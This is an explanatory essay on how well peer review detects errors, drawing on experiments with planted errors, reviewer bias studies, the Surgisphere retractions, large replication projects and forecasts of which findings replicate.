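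Bianchi and colleagues suspect that authors make more mistakes because they rush to meet deadlines. The only evidence from statistical reporting is indirect and suggests otherwise. *Comparing the prevalence of statistical reporting inconsistencies in COVID-19 preprints* found no more inconsistencies in papers on the pandemic than in comparable papers on other subjects, even though researchers presumably wrote the pandemic papers under unusual time pressure.

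Invented citations are a recent kind of mistake. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 and listed 100 invented citations in 51 of them, about 1% of the papers. A member of its staff checked every flagged citation by hand, according to Fortune (2026). At least three reviewers had evaluated each paper. A reviewer can expose an invented citation in a minute by looking it up.

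### What review changed in 93 trial reports

Unlike most journals, the BMC medical journals publish the submitted manuscripts and the reviews. In *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials*, Hopewell, Collins and colleagues (2014) compared the first and last versions of 93 reports of randomised trials from 2012, checking whether each version included the information a trial report should contain. The number of reports that lacked an item at submission is the number that added it during review plus the number that never included it.

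| Information | Missing at submission | Added during review | Still missing in print |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the random sequence was generated | 46 | 11 | 35 |
| How the sequence was concealed | 59 | 9 | 50 |
| Whether the study was blinded | 57 | 11 | 46 |
| How the sample size was calculated | 41 | 9 | 32 |

Across these four items, authors filled in about a fifth of the omissions. The typical paper went through two reviewers and gained 20% in new words, but little of the new text dealt with these basic points of method.

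An omission can hide an error without being one itself. For example, nobody can spot biased randomisation in a report that leaves out the randomisation method. This was the error that reviewers in the *BMJ* trial caught most often.

Reviewers also improved some papers in more important ways. In 27 of the 93, authors toned down their conclusions to fit the results at reviewers' request. Other requests made papers worse. In 15 papers, reviewers led authors to add unplanned analyses without telling readers they were unplanned. Each extra analysis is another chance for a fluke to look like a finding. In three papers, requested changes left the conclusion stronger than the results justified.

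These journals may not be typical, because their reviewers sign reports that anyone can read and so might be less demanding. Hopewell and colleagues also could not see most of the editors' own comments. The sample contains only published papers, so it leaves out bad trials that reviewers persuaded editors to reject.

### How serious are the errors left in print?

Most of the errors in these counts are minor, as are most of those that journals correct. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* (Farrah and Rabb, 2019) found published corrections for 19% of 127 articles on drug trials. Of the 38 errors corrected, six affected the study's conclusions, 20 affected a result but not the conclusions, and 12 were trivial, such as a misspelt name. Some of the errors may have been introduced during production, after peer review. Corrections of major errors took an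 average of 333 days to appear, about twice as long as the rest.

Retractions are much rarer, at most a few in every thousand papers according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). This is partly because most mistakes don't justify a retraction. But journals may also leave a seriously flawed paper unretracted. The journal that published STAR-heart knew about the discrepancies and printed only a note that some of the material had appeared elsewhere. Cole and colleagues showed their readers the full list of discrepancies, and of the 154 who gave an opinion on what should happen, a third wanted the paper retracted and only 10 would have left things as they were.

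Small discrepancies can be signs of more serious problems. Kerry Grens reported in *The Scientist* that a University of Düsseldorf investigation had found evidence of misconduct in stem cell research led by STAR-heart's first author. In October 2025 the *BMJ* published another trial of stem cells for the heart, with more than 400 patients. Retraction Watch's *BMJ retracts cardiac stem cell paper* reports that readers noticed within a week that the article did not match the dataset released with it, and that the journal had not reviewed the dataset before publication. The *BMJ* retracted the trial in March 2026. BMJ Group's *The BMJ retracts stem cell trial* (2026) gives reasons that include a discrepancy in the number of participants and the inclusion of people outside the trial's age limits.

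Reviewers could have missed many more errors than these minimum counts show, because reading a paper reveals only certain kinds of error. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026), an AI agent redid calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about the methods of roughly 42% of them. The agent's 88 objections were not confirmed as errors, but 85 of them came up only after it had run a calculation. Reading alone would have raised concerns about fewer than 2% of the papers.

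## Does a convincing presentation make errors harder to see?

Some errors visible on the page may get past reviewers because the rest of the paper looks believable. To test this, experimenters have to keep the errors the same and change only how believable the paper looks. A few experiments have come close, but most of them mainly measured how highly reviewers rated the paper. A reviewer can rate a paper too highly without missing any particular error.

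### One trial with two results

Emerson, Warme and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Testing for the presence of positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010). They invented a randomised trial of antibiotics to prevent infection after joint replacement or spine surgery. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, all the fictional patients received a dose before the operation, and half continued for another 24 hours. One treatment worked better than the other in one version of the manuscript, while neither worked better in the second. Both versions had identical methods sections and the same five planted errors in the same places.

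Seth Leopold, the surgeon who presented the results, chose this topic because surgeons were still debating which treatment to use, so either finding should have mattered to patients. The reviewers worked for two orthopaedic journals, and Okike later tested the effect of famous authors' names at one of them. They knew they might receive a test manuscript during the year, but not which one it was. The study randomly assigned each of the 238 reviewers one version of the manuscript, and 210 returned a report.

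| | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average errors found, out of 5 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average score for the methods | 8.24 | 7.53 |

*Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, describes all three differences as forms of the same bias, but only the second concerns missed errors. The average reviewer found 17% of the errors in the no-difference version and 8% in the positive one. If all five errors were equally easy to spot, two independent reviewers would both miss a given error 69% of the time in the no-difference version and 84% of the time in the positive one.

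Reviewers may have good reason to read a trial more critically when it found no difference. A trial with too few patients can easily miss a real difference, so its size matters more when it reports none. This might justify a slightly lower score for the same methods, although Leopold thinks the result shouldn't affect how reviewers grade them. But the errors were just as wrong in the positive version, so this doesn't excuse reviewers for overlooking them there.

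As in the earlier experiments, some reviewers may have noticed errors they didn't mention. This makes little difference to the editor, because an error that nobody reports is likely to stay in the paper.

The preference for positive results was much stronger at *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, where 98% of reviewers recommended the positive version and 71% recommended the other. At *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

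Evidence from outside this experiment is also mixed. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed real submissions and found that the odds of publication were 1.3 times as high for studies with positive results, after adjusting for study quality and other characteristics. The confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 1.96, so positive results may have given no advantage or nearly doubled the odds. Discover magazine describes an experiment at a 2015 psychology conference that found a weaker preference for significant results than earlier studies had, perhaps because the organisers and participants were unusually aware of the problem. Both studies examined which results people prefer, so they do not show whether reviewers elsewhere would also miss more errors in a positive paper, or whether they would miss twice as many.

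### Results the reviewer wants to believe

An older experiment tested reviewers on results that agreed or disagreed with their views. For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) approached 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted using rewards to change behaviour. At the time, other psychologists were arguing that rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop, which behaviourists mostly denied.

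The reviewers received a short paper about an invented experiment in which some preschool children won toys for solving puzzles. In one group's version, the rewarded children stayed interested afterwards, as a behaviourist would expect. Mahoney reversed this result for a second group by swapping the labels on two curves and the matching data. A third group saw no results. The last two groups saw ambiguous results, which the discussion section presented as support for the behaviourist view in one version and as evidence against it in the other.

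A typing mistake gave Mahoney an unplanned test of error detection. The methods section described eight children divided into groups of three, which is impossible. Reviewers who saw the results had a second clue, because the table listed twelve children. The ratings below run from 0 to 6.

| Version | Reviewers | Methods rating | Recommendation | Noticed the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome results | 12 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
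| Unwelcome results | 14 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 14 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Ambiguous, welcome discussion | 13 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Ambiguous, unwelcome discussion | 14 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

The gap between the first two groups is large, but the groups are small (3 of 12 reviewers versus 10 of 14) and the difference is only just statistically significant (p ≈ 0.047). Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' views from the journal they worked for instead of asking them.

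The group without results gives a rough baseline, although its reviewers had only one clue to the mistake. Compared with them, reviewers with welcome results did slightly worse and those with unwelcome results did much better. If that pattern is real, unwelcome results made reviewers more alert, and welcome ones may have had little effect on how carefully they read. Emerson's experiment had no such baseline, so it can't show whether the positive result made reviewers careless or the other result made them suspicious.

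The reviewers who received ambiguous results gave the lowest recommendations, yet only 11 of the 27 mentioned the mistake. If wanting to reject a paper were enough to make people find its errors, these reviewers should have found the mistake most often. Perhaps the ambiguous data already gave them enough reason to reject, and they stopped there, as Greenhalgh did after listing three fatal flaws.

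Mahoney's figures also show why a methods rating is a poor substitute for an error count. Among reviewers who saw clearly positive or negative results, the methods rating had a 0.94 correlation with the overall recommendation. Reviewers who disliked the paper marked everything down, including a procedure that others had praised. One reviewer who saw welcome results called the paper "a very fine study", while one who saw unwelcome results found "so many problems" that it was hard to know where to begin.

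### Famous and unknown authors

In experiments, authors' names have had large effects on reviewers' ratings and recommendations but no clear effect on error detection. In Okike's test, 87% of reviewers recommended acceptance when they saw two famous surgeons' names, and 68% when they saw no names, Medical Xpress reports. The version with the names also scored about one point higher out of ten, and the difference was significant in seven of the eight categories that reviewers graded, Okike told Retraction Watch.

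Both groups in Okike's study found less than one of the five planted errors on average, which left little room for famous names to lower the number. But Emerson's reviewers started from a similarly low level, and the experimenters still found a difference. Okike had only 119 reviewers, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. On the evidence so far, a famous name makes reviewers more generous, but nobody has shown that it makes them miss more errors.

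Okike compared famous names with no names, but did not test whether being unknown is a disadvantage. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested the effects of both famous and unknown names. It used a real finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. A finance journal invited more than 3,300 people to review the paper and received 534 reports. For the main comparison, the invitation gave no names, so an author's fame could not influence who agreed to review. Reviewers then received a manuscript showing Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

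| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name were more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions and that the figures and tables were appropriate. Huber and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, where people who have a good impression of one quality assume the others are good too.

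A reviewer might defend this by saying that a Nobel laureate's record is evidence about the work. Someone who can't check every calculation in a few hours has some reason to trust an author who has usually been right. That defence is fairly good for the parts of a paper a reviewer can't check, but poor for the tables and figures, which reviewers could examine whoever the author was.

The study had no planted errors and no independent measure of the paper's quality, so it can't show whether reviewers overlooked faults in Smith's version, invented faults in Inoua's, or noticed the same faults in both and judged them differently. It also used only one paper and one pair of names, and reviewers may have inferred more from the names than how famous each author was. Trust in an author may do more direct harm in mathematics, where it has helped some false proofs stay accepted.

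A manuscript's language can also affect reviewers. Science News reports that in the Scandinavian experiment by Nylenna, Riis and Karlsson, reviewers who read the manuscript in English missed more of its planted errors than those who read it in their own language. English may have made the work look more impressive, but the difficulty of reading a foreign language could explain the difference on its own.

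### Bohannon's hoax

The science journalist John Bohannon tested whether journals would notice an obviously bad paper by sending versions of an invented one to 304 open-access journals, which make articles free to read and often charge authors a fee. The paper claimed that a molecule from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells. When his article, *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (*Science*, 2013), went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. The others had not decided or appeared to be defunct.

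A competent reviewer could have rejected the paper from its text and graphs alone, although only a request for the original records could have revealed that the whole study was invented. A caption said that the effect grew with the dose, but the graph showed the same effect at every dose, from the lowest to one 100,000 times higher. The likely reason was alcohol, which is toxic to cells. According to the methods section, the molecule had been dissolved in a liquid containing a lot of alcohol, while the untreated cells used for comparison had received none. A second experiment supposedly showed that the molecule made radiation more effective, but its comparison cells had received no radiation.

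Not all 157 acceptances happened because reviewers missed these flaws. Only 106 journals showed any sign of having reviewed the paper, and most of their reviews dealt with layout, formatting and language. Reviewers raised scientific problems with just 36 of the submissions, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway.

Bohannon's hoax is weak evidence about strong journals, because he took many of his targets from a list of publishers suspected of collecting a fee for each accepted paper without having anyone read the submissions. An acceptance that results from this business model doesn't show what a careful reader would notice. *PLOS ONE*, which reviews for soundness, asked about the study's ethics and then rejected the paper for its scientific quality. Bohannon sent the paper to no subscription journals, so the results can't show whether open-access journals are worse. Journals owned by Elsevier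 and Sage were among those that accepted it, so a respectable publisher doesn't guarantee that a journal will catch such errors.

The paper's errors were also far from plausible. A good journal could reject every manuscript like it and still miss one serious mistake in a paper that otherwise looks sound.

### Surgisphere

In May 2020, two of the most prestigious medical journals, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published studies of COVID-19 patients that relied on a hospital database owned by the company Surgisphere. The *New England Journal* paper covered 8,910 patients and found that two common types of heart and blood-pressure drug did not appear to increase the risk of harm. *The Lancet*'s paper, published three weeks later, covered 96,032 patients and linked the malaria drugs chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine to about 30% more deaths. The World Health Organization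 paused recruitment to the hydroxychloroquine part of its trial. By early June, both papers had been retracted.

Six days after *The Lancet*'s paper appeared, James Watson and about 200 other researchers listed ten problems in an open letter, *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity* (2020). A reviewer could have seen several of them in the paper itself. It did not name the hospitals or countries that supplied the data, and there had been no ethics review. Patients on different continents were improbably alike. On all six, between 38.4% and 40.8% had received antiviral drugs. Average doses of hydroxychloroquine were 100 mg a day above the American regulator's recommendation, although two thirds of the data came from North America.

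To notice other problems, a reviewer had to look up public figures. For example, the paper reported more hospital deaths in Australia than the whole country had recorded over the same period. Surgisphere replied that it had put one Asian hospital in the wrong category.

The *New England Journal* paper had similar problems, described in a second open letter, *Expression of concern regarding data integrity and results* (2020). The paper reported 346 confirmed cases in three Turkish hospitals by 15 March 2020, but Turkey's health ministry had counted only 191 in the whole country by 18 March. It also reported 706 patients in seven British hospitals when no London borough had more than 100 confirmed cases. A reviewer who knew the early course of the pandemic might have found these numbers odd, and could have checked them in a few minutes.

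None of this could establish whether the patients existed, because that required the database, which even some of the papers' authors had not seen. After the letters, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, who had written *The Lancet*'s paper with Surgisphere's founder, arranged an outside audit. *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (2020) explains that the company refused to hand over the full dataset and its contracts with clients, and the auditors withdrew. According to TCTMD's *COVID-19 Upset*, the *New England Journal*'s paper was retracted for a similar reason, because its authors had no access to the raw data and could not give them to an auditor.

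People disagreed about how much to blame the reviewers. Elizabeth Loder, the *BMJ*'s head of research, said that reviewers and editors would find it difficult to detect deliberate and careful fabrication (Wise, *Data transparency*). Chris Chambers, who works on reproducibility at Cardiff University, said that normal review should have resolved such basic concerns, and that the failure to do so raised serious questions about editing at both journals (Research Professional News, *Papers in Lancet and NEJM retracted over data access issues*).

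Loder is right that no reviewer could have proved fabrication from the manuscript. But a reviewer didn't have to prove it. The Turkish figures alone were a good enough reason to ask for the data before publication, and a refusal would have been informative. *The Lancet* seems to have accepted part of this criticism. For studies of large real-world datasets it now requires at least one reviewer who knows the dataset in detail, and it asks reviewers directly whether they have concerns about research integrity, according to MDedge's *Could the Surgisphere Lancet and NEJM retractions debacle happen again?*

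The open letter can lead readers to overestimate what two or three reviewers would have seen. It collected the best observations of hundreds of researchers, who had read *The Lancet*'s paper closely because it disrupted their trials. The signatories asked the journal to publish its reviews. Without the reviews, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers missed the anomalies or asked about them and accepted a poor answer.

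The *New England Journal* paper came out before *The Lancet*'s, and its Turkish figures were as easy to check in early May as they were a month later. Yet the open letter about it came only after *The Lancet*'s paper had made people suspicious of Surgisphere. *The Lancet*'s paper had an alarming finding that stopped clinical trials, whereas the earlier paper's finding was reassuring.

### Reviewers check hardest where something already looks wrong

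A reviewer with about four hours can't verify everything and has to choose what to examine closely. Emerson's and Mahoney's experiments suggest that reviewers choose partly by looking for signs of trouble, and that they treat a disappointing or unwelcome result as one. The evidence is fairly thin. Of the experiments discussed here that were designed to count missed errors, only Emerson's found a clear difference, and Mahoney's result depends on one typing mistake and 26 people. Neither experiment recorded what reviewers looked at, so this explanation is inferred from their reports.

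It also fits the earlier tests, in which reviewers who recommended rejection had found more of the planted errors. Finding errors makes reviewers want to reject a paper, but reviewers who already doubt a paper may also be more likely to look for errors. If so, reviewers may catch a single error in an otherwise clean paper less often than they caught errors in the *BMJ* trial (about 30%), because no other flaw would make them suspicious.

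This is a sensible use of a busy reviewer's time. It works well when a mistake produces a strange result, but badly when the result is the one everyone expected.

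## What does the replication crisis show about peer review?

In the 2010s, researchers discovered that about half of published findings in several fields do not recur when others repeat the study with new data. It is hard to say how far reviewers are to blame for this replication crisis, because a reviewer can check everything in a manuscript, find nothing wrong and still approve a false finding. Small samples and unpublished negative results can produce failures on this scale without a mistake in any manuscript, though Aczel and colleagues report that critics attribute the crisis partly to reviews that gave papers too little scrutiny. A better criticism of peer review is that journals don't normally ask reviewers to predict whether a finding will replicate, even though researchers who try to predict this are right about 70% of the time.

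### What the replication projects found

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported the best-known of these projects. Despite its title, the project tested replication. Using new participants, 270 researchers repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals. They obtained the original materials where they could, invited the original authors to comment on the plans, and registered the plans publicly before collecting data.

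Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. The replications had an average power of 92%, where power is the chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real and as large as assumed. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 should have been significant again, but only 35 were. The replication rate was 50% in cognitive psychology and 25% in social psychology.

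*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) summarises two smaller projects led by the economist Colin Camerer. In 2016 his team repeated 18 experiments from two top economics journals, and 11 replicated. In 2018 it repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 replicated.

For *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) planned to repeat 193 laboratory experiments from 53 high-impact papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers. These 50 experiments included 97 positive effects that the original papers had reported as numbers and tested for significance. The team expected about 87% of these effects to be significant again if the original results were accurate, but only 43% were.

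Missing information was one reason the team completed so few experiments. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, found that the data needed to calculate effect sizes were public for only 4 of the 193 experiments, and that many papers left out basic statistics. It is fair to blame reviewers in part for the missing statistics, because they could have noticed the omissions by reading the papers.

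The broadest results are from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Counted by paper, 49% replicated. The rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the team tested only 13 education papers, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

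Two other projects had similar results. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 experiments that had recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) report on well-cited studies of social psychology and decision making that students at the University of Hong Kong had repeated.

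| Findings repeated | Number | Significant again, in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 97 | 36% |
| Economics experiments (2016) | 18 | 61% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | 21 | 62% |
| Cancer biology (2021) | 97 effects | 43% |
| Online experiments (2024) | 26 | 54% |
| Classic psychology studies (2026) | 28 | 57% |
| Social and behavioural sciences (2026) | 164 papers | 49% |

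The teams chose their studies in different ways, and their replications differed in statistical power, as Gordon and colleagues point out for the earlier projects, so these results are not a ranking of fields.

### How the success rate changes with the criterion

Nosek and Errington (2017), in *Making sense of replications*, observe that replication is easy to define as repeating a study and getting the same result, but it is hard to decide what counts as the same. Suppose the original study found a large effect and the replication finds one half that size, which is still statistically significant. The effect seems to exist, but the original estimate was badly wrong. Now suppose the replication finds an effect of the same size as the original, but with p = 0.06. By the usual criterion of statistical significance, the first replication succeeded and the second failed, although the second agrees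 better with the original.

Most large projects therefore report several criteria:

| Criterion | Psychology (2015) | Cancer biology | SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant, in the same direction | 36% | 43% | 49% |
| Original effect lies within the replication's 95% confidence interval | 47% | 18% | 29% |
| Significant when original and replication data are combined | 68% | 62% | 75% |

The second criterion is strict about effect size. A large, precise replication that finds a real but smaller effect will fail it, while a small, imprecise one may pass because its interval is so wide. The third is generous because a strong original result can outweigh a weak replication. It makes sense only if the original result is unbiased, which is in doubt. The cancer team also found that 79% of effects were in the same direction as the original ones, but 50% would be expected by chance.

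SCORE applied 13 criteria for replication success, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion. In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) examined these criteria with simulations and concluded that, at typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often don't provide enough information to tell whether a finding replicated. His reanalysis combined the results of each original and its replication, using methods that correct for bias in the original. Depending on the method, between 59% and 81% of the pairs gave evidence of some effect, but the combined estimates were much closer to the replication's result than to the original's.

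So when half of the findings fail to replicate, the safer conclusion is that published effects are usually too large, not that half of the findings were false. In psychology, the average effect (as a correlation) fell from 0.40 in the original studies to 0.20 in the replications. In SCORE the median fell from 0.25 to 0.10, and in cancer biology the median effect was 85% smaller. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* that even among findings that hold up, the true effect was about 71% of the published one.

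### Rerunning the original analysis

A failed reproduction is closer to an error in the ordinary sense. Bad luck in sampling can't explain it, because the second analyst uses the same data. Either the paper is wrong, its description is incomplete, or the second analyst made a mistake.

The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises SCORE's reproduction tests. Data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Of the 143 papers the teams could test, 74% reproduced at least approximately and 54% precisely. Where authors had shared both data and code, 91% reproduced at least approximately and 77% precisely. Where analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as a census, the figures were 38% and 11%. Many of these failures therefore probably reflect missing instructions rather than wrong results.

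*What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports the same pattern in 64 articles that *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. When 67 teams tested the articles starting from the authors' final dataset, they fully reproduced 58.2%, and 9.0% failed completely. Starting from the raw data, they fully reproduced 28.4%, and 37.3% failed. The difficult part was reconstructing how the authors had cleaned the data, excluded participants and built their variables. A reviewer who reads only the manuscript cannot check these steps.

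### How a false finding gets past a perfect review

Significance tests let through some false findings by design. With the usual threshold of 5%, a study of an effect that doesn't exist still has a 5% chance of a significant result. The share of significant findings that are true depends on this threshold, on power, and on how many of the tested hypotheses were true in the first place:

true share = (p × w) / (p × w + a × (1 − p))

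Here p is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, w is the power and a is the significance threshold. If 20% of hypotheses are true, power is 50% and the threshold is 0.05, the share of significant results that are true is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.04), or 71%. With 20% power, it is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.04), or 50%.

This example uses 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true. The last row assumes that someone then repeats every significant study, with a 90% chance of detecting a true effect.

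| | 50% power | 20% power |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses with a significant result | 100 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| False hypotheses with a significant result | 40 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Share of significant findings that are true | 71% | 50% |
| Share of significant findings that replicate | 65% | 46% |

The 40 false findings in this example come from sound experiments, correctly analysed and honestly reported, so a reviewer would see no difference in quality between them and the true ones. Yet the replication rates in the last row are close to those that the real projects found. Nobody knows what share of tested hypotheses is true in any field, so the match doesn't prove that the real failures came about this way, but it does show that a replication rate of about 50% is compatible with reviewers who never miss an error. The Open Science Collaboration cites a theoretical analysis in which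 John Ioannidis also took publishing and analytic practices into account and estimated that more than half of research results are false.

Low power also exaggerates real effects. A small study's estimate is imprecise and has to be unusually high to reach significance. With 50% power, an estimate has to be at least as large as the true effect to be significant. With 20% power it has to be about 1.75 times as large, so every significant estimate in the right direction overstates the effect by at least three quarters. If journals publish mostly significant results, most of the effects readers see will be exaggerated.

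Reviewers can screen for low power because the manuscript reports the sample size. In the example, a journal that rejected every study with 20% power and accepted only those with 50% would raise the true share of its findings from 50% to 71%. A reviewer who approves a tiny study has overlooked a real weakness. But that weakness applies equally to the true and false findings from studies of that size, so noticing it doesn't tell the reviewer which findings are true.

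### What the manuscript leaves out

The calculation so far assumes that researchers run one analysis per hypothesis and report it whatever the result. In practice, many don't.

Selective reporting means publishing the results that worked and leaving out the rest. If 20 teams independently test an effect that doesn't exist, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a significant result. That team writes a paper, and the others move on. The paper's reviewers see one well-run experiment with p < 0.05. The evidence against it is in 19 other laboratories, and even the team that wrote the paper may not know about it. The same thing can happen within one laboratory, or within one study that measures 20 outcomes and reports one.

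Published results contain a clear sign of this. In the example with 50% power, only 140 of the 1,000 studies are significant, and even if every hypothesis were true, only 500 would be. But 97 of the 100 original psychology studies reported a positive result, and when Tyner and colleagues examined all the claims in a sample of 200 papers, they estimated that 89.6% were significant. Researchers could get such figures honestly only if nearly all their hypotheses were true and nearly all their studies had very high power, in which case most of the replications should have succeeded. It is much more likely that many negative results were never published. An editor might notice this across hundreds of papers but couldn't see it in a single manuscript.

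Flexible analysis is harder to spot because every step can look reasonable. A researcher has to decide which participants to exclude, which variables to adjust for, how to combine measures into one score, and when to stop collecting data. Someone who tries a few versions and keeps the one with a significant result may sincerely believe it was the best. The methods section describes the chosen analysis accurately and doesn't mention the others.

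To test how much these choices matter, a SCORE team led by Aczel had at least five analysts independently reanalyse the data behind each of 100 papers, making their own decisions about how to do it. According to the Center for Open Science, only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the paper within a narrow margin (0.05 on a standard scale of effect size). The analysts reached the same conclusion as the paper in 74% of reanalyses, found no effect or nothing conclusive in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%. They were not trying to produce a significant result, but an author who was would have a similar range of defensible analyses to choose from.

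In the formula, flexibility in analysis greatly lowers the share of significant results that are true. If trying several analyses raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to 20%, the 800 false hypotheses yield 160 significant results instead of 40. With 50% power, that share drops from 71% to 38%. The actual drop would be a little smaller, because trying several analyses also makes true effects more likely to reach significance.

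Peer review can make both problems worse. Authors who expect reviewers to prefer positive results, as reviewers did in Emerson's study, have a reason to leave null results unpublished and to keep trying analyses until one gives a positive result. Reviewers also sometimes request unplanned analyses, as Hopewell and colleagues found. Even reviewers who caught every error would contribute to false findings if they favored positive results or requested such analyses.

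### Other explanations for a failed replication

Blaming reviewers for a failed replication assumes that the original finding was false and that the manuscript gave a visible reason to doubt it. The second assumption is wrong for all the false findings in the example above. The first can also be wrong, as people who run replication projects often stress. Tyner and colleagues write that a single failed replication doesn't justify concluding that the original research was wrong.

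Chance is the simplest explanation for the failed replications. With 92% power, about 8 of the 97 psychology replications should have failed even if every original result had been accurate, which leaves 54 of the 62 failures to explain. But this calculation assumes that the original effect sizes were accurate. If a true effect is only half as large as the published one, a replication with 90% power to detect the published effect has only about 37% power to detect the true one. Gordon and colleagues raise this problem for the 2015 psychology project and the 2016 economics project, which both based their sample sizes on the original effects.

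Camerer's team designed the 2018 project to avoid replications too weak to detect a real effect. Whenever a first attempt failed, they collected more data until they had a 90% chance of detecting an effect half the original size. Eight of the 21 findings still failed to replicate. Weak replications can therefore explain some of the failures in the earlier projects, but probably not most failures in general.

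A replication may also fail because conditions have changed. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today has to choose between Obama, the current president and the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on why the effect was supposed to occur. In cancer biology, Errington and colleagues note that a finding may hold only under narrower conditions than the original researchers believed, or that nobody may yet understand which details of the method matter. If so, the original paper claimed too much, but a reviewer may have had no way to know.

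The online experiments are a good test of this explanation because the replications changed so little. Holzmeister and colleagues recruited people from the same website as the original studies, with the same restrictions on who could take part, and used samples 3.5 times as large on average. Twelve of the 26 experiments failed to replicate, and in those 12 the average effect was about 3% of the original. Neither a small sample nor a different population convincingly explains why these effects almost vanished. Most of these original findings were probably flukes, or gross exaggerations of very small effects.

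Some replications may also have failed because the replicators did poor work. Errington and colleagues list failures in carrying out the protocol among the possible causes, and these are a serious concern for delicate laboratory experiments. There is some evidence against this explanation in psychology, where the Open Science Collaboration found that the replication team's experience and expertise had almost no relationship with success. The strength of the original evidence mattered more, and findings with lower p-values replicated more often. Surprising findings replicated less often.

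A successful replication also doesn't show that the reviewers did their job well. If the original study used a faulty measure or compared groups that differed from the start, a faithful replication will have the same fault and may well give the same wrong answer, even if a reviewer could have seen the flaw in the methods section. A field's replication rate therefore doesn't, by itself, show how well its reviewers catch visible errors.

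### Can researchers tell which findings will replicate?

In four of the replication projects, researchers forecast the results before they were public. They read the original papers and the replication plans, answered a survey about each finding's chance of replicating, and then traded in a prediction market. Each contract paid out only if a particular finding replicated, so its price could serve as the group's estimate of that probability. A price above 50% counted as a prediction that the finding would replicate.

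Gordon and colleagues pooled the results for 103 findings. The last column below shows a baseline score, which someone would get by giving every finding in the project the same answer and happening to choose the more common one.

| Project | Findings | Market right | Survey right | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 40 | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| Economics (2016) | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
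| Many Labs 2, psychology | 24 | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | 21 | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| All four | 103 | 73% | 66% | 51% |

The forecasts for *Nature* and *Science* were impressively accurate, but those for economics were no better than predicting that all 18 findings would replicate. On average, the forecasts were well above the baseline but still wrong about one finding in four.

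Newer forecasts have been about as accurate or slightly less so. In the project on classic psychology studies, the market and the survey each got 18 of 28 right (64%). Predicting success every time would have got 16 right. In SCORE, forecasters assessed 3,000 papers, and 37 high-powered replications were used to test their predictions. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports 73% accuracy for prediction markets and surveys and 68% for structured group discussion.

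Holzmeister and colleagues used a market to choose which experiments to repeat. Of the 41 candidates, they repeated the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two at random. Ten of the 12 highest-priced experiments replicated, compared with four of the 12 lowest-priced. The groups are small, but the difference suggests that replication failures are at least partly predictable.

#### What the forecasters may have noticed

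Much of the useful information seems to have been in the original p-values. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite pooled data in which original findings with a p-value below 0.005 replicated 74% of the time, while those reported as significant with a higher p-value replicated 28% of the time. Someone who predicted success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right between 72% and 74% of the time, about as often as the markets.

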